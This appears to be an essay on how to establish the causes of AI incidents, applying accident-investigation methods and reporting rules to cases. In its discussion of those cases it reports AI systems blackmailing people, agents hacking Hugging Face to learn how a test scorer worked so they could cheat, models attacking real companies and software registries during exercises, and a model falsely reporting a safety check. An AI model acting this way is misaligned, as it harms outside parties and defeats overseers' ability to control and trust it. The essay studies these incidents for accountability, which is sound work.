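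Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that investigators choose both where to end a causal chain and how to explain each link. Before an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilot asked for an approach via a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. R stood for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes the request or the entry, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how one led to the other, each of them sufficient. They include a pilot who did not check the course, a chart that labelled Rozo as R, and the lack of an international standard for navigation data. Leveson also cites the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component met its specification and the fault lay in how the components worked together.

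*The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. An airliner in a hangar is only complicated, because engineers can take it apart and describe it. In service it becomes complex, because what happens also depends on tired crews, local rules and politics. Investigators of a take-off accident in Taipei could have stopped at a burnt-out taxiway light, or they could have asked why international rules on such lights did not cover the airport and traced that to Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations.

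AI products can also fail when no single component appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues describe a failure in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends a more traditional view, the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In this model, an accident happens when several layers of defence all have holes at once. Each failed layer is a but-for cause, because the accident would not have happened if that layer had held. Hopkins concedes that every accident has endless but-for causes. For example, a worker injured on the job would not have been injured there if they had stayed home. Investigators should therefore concentrate on the causes that somebody can control.

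This is a good reply to Cook, whose own premise supports it. If every small failure was necessary, correcting any one of them would have prevented the accident, and an on-and-off test can check this. Cook's objection is a reason to stop writing "*the* root cause", not to stop verifying causes. It also applies better to rare disasters than to a chatbot that makes the same false promise every day. Ladkin (2012) gives production-line quality control as one of the two main uses of root cause analysis, for example to find out why a fifth of a plant's items fail inspection.

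Leveson's argument is harder to answer when the aim is prevention. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the chemical plant's managers had cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff. A worker then left a disk out of a pipe during washing. Leveson argues that if this had not set off the accident, something else would have. The missing disk may have been necessary for the leak that night, but putting it in would have left the plant almost as dangerous. A verified contributing cause is therefore most useful when many possible accidents depend on it. For example, sealing the test network would have prevented Mythos 5's attack on outsiders whatever reasoning led the model to it. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) still counts component failures among the causes of accidents and adds others, such as poor management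 and unsafe software requirements.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

Epidemiologists often must judge causes without an on-and-off test, because they cannot expose people to a suspected poison to see who falls ill. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) sets out nine viewpoints from which to examine an association before calling it causal. Hill, a British medical statistician, regarded none of them as conclusive or indispensable. They are meant to help decide whether there is "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us".

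One of Hill's examples is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one. The refinery had made changes to its works in 1923, before anybody suspected a hazard, and no man who joined after that year developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill accepted the figures as proof of a grave hazard.

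The table applies the nine viewpoints to the theory that Claude learned to blackmail people from stories about misbehaving AI in its pretraining data. Most of the figures come from the small models that Tice and colleagues trained.

| Viewpoint | Question | Evidence for the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | Is the effect much more common with the cause? | Weak. More such stories raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, and not at all on the questions kept back |
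| Consistency | Do different kinds of study agree? | Unclear. Several developers' models blackmailed, but they probably read many of the same stories |
| Specificity | Is the effect limited to those exposed? | Unknown. Nearly every large model has read such stories |
| Temporality | Did the cause come first? | Yes |
| Gradient | Does more of the cause produce more of the effect? | Partly. The rate was 31% with little text about AI, 45% with the usual amount and 51% with added bad examples |
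| Plausibility | Does a known mechanism fit? | Yes, but one fits the rival theories too |
| Coherence | Does it agree with other known facts? | Not entirely. After assistant training, the model with extra bad stories was less misaligned than the ordinary one |
| Experiment | Does removing the cause help? | Possibly. Filtering helped, but it removed most other text about AI as well |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Yes. Narrow bad advice can cause broad misbehaviour |

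The theory is still only a candidate explanation after this check. Of Hill's criteria for causation, strength, gradient and experiment carry over best to trained models. They should be more informative than in medicine, because a developer can set the dose of the suspected cause. Temporality is trivial for pretraining but useful later in training, when a checkpoint can show that a behavior existed before the model was trained on the suspected data. Plausibility is worth little, since almost any story about a model's training sounds plausible, and Hill did not insist on it even in medicine.

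Hill's consistency criterion applies to trained models only if the studies do not share a source of error. Hill describes a survey that asked ulcer patients and, for comparison, hernia patients about recent crises at home. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to hospital for a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation. The survey would therefore find more crises among the ulcer patients even if crises did not cause ulcers, and repeating it would repeat the mistake. Testing ten models trained on the same web text has the same weakness.

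Hill also thought that the evidence needed for action depends on the consequences of being wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but only very strong evidence would justify making people give up smoking. By the same reasoning, a developer could add stories about well-behaved AI to its training data on slight evidence, since being wrong would do little harm, as long as it does not claim to have found the cause of the failure.

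### Probable cause

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) usually cannot repeat a crash either. Under its investigation rules, it determines "one or more probable causes" of an accident and does not assign blame or liability (NTSB, 2022). AOPA, a US pilots' association, explains in *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation* that federal law also keeps these findings out of civil trials.

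On July 17, 1996, TWA flight 800 exploded off New York, killing all 230 people on board. Dekker and colleagues recall that the investigators hoped for a "eureka part", a broken component that would explain everything, but never found one. The NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean Trans World Airlines Flight 800* gives the probable cause as an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre wing tank. The board could not determine with certainty what ignited the vapour, but considered a short circuit outside the tank the most likely source. It separately listed as contributing factors a design philosophy that relied entirely on keeping sparks out of fuel tanks, and heat sources under the tank with nothing to protect the vapour from them.

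The board could recommend a remedy without knowing what produced the spark. In 1996, four years before it adopted the probable cause, it asked for changes that would keep explosive vapour out of the tanks, such as filling the empty space with nitrogen. These changes would protect an aircraft against a spark from any source.

A probable cause can be corrected, but only on new evidence or proof of an error. NTSB's *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014) rejects a petition from a group who argued from radar data that a more powerful explosion had thrown debris sideways. The board found that the true uncertainty in the radar bearings was about ten times what the group had assumed, too large to support the claim. The group also submitted 20 new witness summaries, but counting them all as new witnesses raised the share who had seen a streak of light only from 35% to 35.2%.

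A finding in this form would suit the blackmail case. The probable cause would be safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The source of the blackmail response would remain uncertain, though pretraining text about AI would be the most likely of those Anthropic considered. The remedy would be safety training that covers work as an agent, which should help whatever the source, much as nitrogen protects against any spark.

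The board reached its "most likely" finding after a four-year investigation and had no commercial interest in the aircraft, whereas Anthropic was judging its own training. The board also could not repeat the crash with different wiring, but Anthropic or another developer could train small models with and without the suspected stories. Calling a training-level cause "probable" therefore often means only that nobody has run the test yet.

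## What incident reports must say about causes, and who can test them

A developer can report a cause as only "probable" because nothing requires it to run the test that would confirm or rule out that cause. Several laws and codes require or encourage AI developers to report serious incidents. They set deadlines in days, and the European ones call for an investigation, but none defines when a cause counts as proved. The developer usually holds the model, the records and the training data, so outsiders can rarely check the reported cause without its help.

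### What the rules require

The table compares five sets of rules. Sidhu and colleagues give the EU and Californian deadlines for reporting under the laws.

| Rule | Time allowed for the first report | What the developer must report about the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | A likely link between the system and the harm, followed by an investigation |
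| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The chain of events and a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No standard of proof; it uses California's definition of an incident |
| OECD common reporting framework (voluntary) | None | No standard of proof; it has 29 criteria for describing an incident |

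Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to report an incident once they have established a causal link between their system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Establishing that link doesn't require finding the root cause, as D4 does. If a hospital's triage system contributes to a death, the provider has to report that the system's advice probably led to it, even if nobody knows why the advice was wrong.

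The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, and inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This notice requirement is the most useful part of the article for anyone who wants to run an on-and-off test, because the test needs the system that failed.

The code of practice goes further. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft called for a "root cause analysis" but that the EU had not described how to conduct one or what information to base it on. The final code, published in July 2025, keeps the requirement, and signatories must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A team could meet this requirement with an untested five-whys chain.

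SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires four things in a report: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model. A developer may still have to determine the cause of an incident before it knows whether to report it. For example, an incident can be reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A model that falsely reports running a safety check may be deceiving the developer, or it may have lost track of what it did. Only deception could be reportable, and the developer itself decides which occurred, possibly on no better evidence than the model's own explanation.

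AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026), an online guide, finds the same gap in two of these texts. The OECD's 29 criteria do not cover how to establish the facts that a reporter enters. Article 73 and its draft guidance set out what to report, to whom and by when, and provide a template, but they do not explain how to conduct the investigation.

### Days to report and months to test

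The deadlines suit notification, because a regulator that has to warn hospitals about a faulty system can't wait for a training experiment. But the deadlines are far too short for most tests of a cause.

Testing a line in a system prompt may take an afternoon, but replaying a long incident takes weeks. Anthropic disclosed its three security incidents on July 30, 2026, and withdrew its explanation of them 41 days later, after running replays and examining the models' activations. Anthropic now says its wish to disclose quickly limited the first analysis. If a law had required a final statement of cause within 15 days of the disclosure, the official record would contain the explanation that Anthropic later withdrew.

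Retraining takes longer still. The 32 pretraining runs that a proper comparison might need, at the scale Tice and colleagues used, come to about 640,000 chip-hours. On 500 chips that is

640,000 / (500 × 24) ≈ 53 days

and theirs were small models. The code of practice allows 60 days for the final report after the developer has resolved the incident, which leaves a week to prepare the data and analyse the results. The clock also starts early if "resolved" means that the failure has stopped. xAI switched off Grok's posts on the afternoon they appeared.

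A duty to correct the record would help more than a longer deadline. In the first report, the developer could list possible causes or state that the cause is unknown. In later reports, it would have to state which tests it had run since and which explanations it had dropped. Article 73 and the code already provide for more than one report, so this would need new fields in the template rather than a new law.

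### How collections of incidents record causes

Researchers who study many incidents at once depend on the written account of each. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, sorted 156 serious failures of Microsoft's language-model service into four categories of root cause. When an incident had several contributing factors, they chose the one that appeared first in the written summary.

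Anthropic's post-mortem on Claude Code traced the complaints to three separate changes, the first of which lowered the default reasoning effort. Under such a rule, a summary that listed the changes in the same order would produce only one root cause, reasoning effort, and the statistics would omit the deletion bug and the length limit.

The study checked its labels by relabelling 31 incidents. The two sets of labels agreed in about 90% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. This is a very good score, since kappa is 0 when labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. But kappa measures whether the labelling rule is clear, and two people who both take the first cause in a summary will agree even if the engineer who wrote the summary was wrong.

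A consistent rule for classifying incidents may be good enough for the study's own purpose, which was to find common types of failure and speed up repairs. It becomes a problem when others cite the resulting numbers as causal findings. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), for example, cites the study as finding that 60% of the incidents "stem from" failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model.

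Paul and Nandy's own collection has 150 incidents from systems that combine several AI components. To be included, an incident needed "a documented root cause analysis". That requirement only checks that a document exists, so Eaton's unfinished report on burned valves would have met it. It also skews the sample, because incidents whose cause nobody could find are less likely to have such a document. A missing software update is easier to write up than a reward that trained a model to do the wrong thing, so a collection built this way will probably overrepresent missing updates relative to faulty rewards.

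In the same study, Paul and Nandy also ran active tests, but on a six-part system they built, not on the systems in the recorded incidents. They introduced 23 faults and ran each 100 times with and without a protective measure. In one of the recorded incidents, a company's search index had switched to a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison, while incoming queries still went through the old one. The system gave fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days. Swapping the embedding model in the test system is an "on" test, and it can show that this fault is enough to degrade answers there. To verify the cause of the recorded incident, the company would have had to restore the old index and see the answers recover.

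Pittaras and McGregor's GMF taxonomy is one of several in the AI Incident Database. Its "known" and "potential" marks are better than a bare label because readers can leave out the guesses. But a mark records the labeller's confidence that the label applies, and a labeller who works from news reports will be most confident when the company sounds most confident. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o sycophancy was short and definite. Its second rested on more work, but was more careful and used "may" often. A labeller could reasonably have marked the cause "known" after the first account and "potential" after the second.

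A third value, "tested", would partly fix this if the labeller also had to name the test. No taxonomy in the database covers all of its incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so adding a value would not disrupt a complete set of records. Most entries would probably stay at "potential" because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

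### Who can run which test

| Test | What the investigator needs | Who can usually run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the explanation with the known facts | The published report | Anyone |
| Replay the incident with edits | The full transcript, the same model and control over its safeguards | The developer, or an outsider with special access |
| Read or change the model's internal activity | The weights | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
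| Search the training data and rewards | The data and the records of training | The developer, or an outsider it lets in |
| Retrain without the suspected cause | The data, the training code and a lot of computing power | In practice, only the developer |

Outsiders can run a version of the last test on a small open model, as Zhao and colleagues did with goblins. This shows that a cause can produce the effect, but not that it did so in the model that failed.

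Even replaying an incident takes more than a transcript. Anthropic published the record of Mythos 5's attack on the software registry so that others could build on its analysis, but an outsider trying to replay the attack through an ordinary account would run into the classifiers that block cyberattacks. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with those classifiers switched off and could read the models' full reasoning instead of a summary. They and Anthropic agreed that a few people on each side could see unredacted transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted ones.

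With that access, Järviniemi and colleagues showed that correcting the facts in front of Mythos 5 did not stop its attack. They suspected its training had favoured completing tasks over other considerations, but could not test this. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked the training information and experimental data "required for high-confidence explanations". Their report clearly separates what a replay can establish from what only the developer can find out. AISI was also investigating an incident in its own tests, so neither it nor Anthropic was disinterested. Both are sharing the relevant transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

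METR, an outside organization, had already investigated one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days with about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

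That access changed the explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up a shared message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They held back because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This is a good example of passive verification, because a plan to steal the answers does not easily explain why agents that already had them kept going.

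The investigation could not get much further than that. OpenAI set the range of dates, which left out earlier incidents during training, and METR answered seven agreed questions. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Neither they nor OpenAI's own researchers could use the internal model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. These measures contained the model strongly, but nobody can replay the incident with it while they remain in place. A rule like Article 73's would at least have required OpenAI to inform a regulator before taking them if they could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

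The questions investigators ask also affect which causes they can find. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects that describing agents as "going rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause and hides the conditions that OpenAI had created. METR found one such condition. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible by mistake. Giving the same agents solvable tasks would test whether the impossible tasks were necessary for the attack. METR's scope did not include whether OpenAI's planned remedies dealt with the cause.

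METR did not take payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in credits to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing else important to the conclusions was removed. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its findings, but an accident investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider how a report might affect future access.

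### METR's agreement with Anthropic

The agreement over Anthropic's four incidents is more generous. Anthropic says the initial period is eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it and METR can have as long as it considers necessary. METR also gets transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering files for METR, before its review began, and the set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In 8D terms, preparing for an outside check led Anthropic to correct its problem description (D2).

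METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two other pieces it has published about Anthropic give some idea of the terms it works under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Researchers had much better access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping competitors.

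Competitors would want to see training data and rewards, so an outside review of a training-level cause may end with a conclusion that readers have to take on trust. This is still better than having only the developer's word, particularly if the reviewers can state which conclusions depend on evidence they had to leave out, as METR could.

Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention retraining. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data, and thinks experiments that remove part of the training data would also help. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. An outsider would not need to hold the data to run such an experiment. METR could choose which data or reward to remove, write down what it expects to happen, and have Anthropic train the models. METR would then test them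 without knowing which ones had the data or reward removed.

All of this access is voluntary for now. According to Singh, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they will let outside evaluators see about as much as their own staff can. OpenAI also supports the part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, that would require independent verification. Verifying a company's safety claims would not automatically include experiments on the cause of an incident, so a law would have to provide for those experiments explicitly.

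### A sample cause entry

The entry below uses Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident and covers one causal claim. A full report would need an entry for each causal claim in its explanation.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Incident | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a security exercise, in four runs |
| Claim | The absence of any sign that access was forbidden helped the attack to continue |
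| Tests run | Anthropic replayed the incident with and without a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted. As a comparison, it added a record showing that the company was real |
| Results | The model acted against the company in 69% of runs with no edit, 67% with the record and 23% with the banner. Estimated probability of necessity: 0.67 (95% interval about 0.42 to 0.81, assuming 48 independent runs per condition and a banner that never provokes an attack) |
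| Rival causes left open | The model may have wrongly believed that it had permission, or it may never have considered the question. It may also have read the banner as a rule of the exercise |
| Not tested | Whether a banner would have prevented the attack from starting. What in training led the model to attack without checking for permission |
| Confidence | High that the banner reduces attacks in the replay. Moderate that its absence contributed to the real attack. No finding about training |
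| Next test | Show the model a banner that forbids access before it has chosen a target |

Anthropic's suggestion that the model believed it was authorised is listed among the rival causes, not in the claim. The company record is worth including because it answers the obvious objection that any new text would have interrupted the attack.

The confidence field has three parts because a single rating would hide the differences between them. A reader who saw only "high" might assume that Anthropic knew why its training had produced such a model. The ratings are still judgments, and another investigator might rate the second part lower because each replay starts with an attack already under way.

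If Anthropic had used this form for its July explanation, it could have entered only that it had read the models' reasoning under "tests run". The rival causes would have included that the reasoning was an excuse. Using the form would not have delayed the disclosure, and it would have shown readers that the explanation was still an unproved candidate.

Companies may resist putting rival causes in writing because a customer's lawyer could quote them in court. US law protects the NTSB's findings of probable cause from that use, and legislators could protect cause entries similarly while still letting courts use the underlying facts. A developer could also avoid reaching a conclusion by listing too many rival causes. The "next test" field is meant to make this harder, especially if a regulator requires the developer to give a date for the test and name who will run it.
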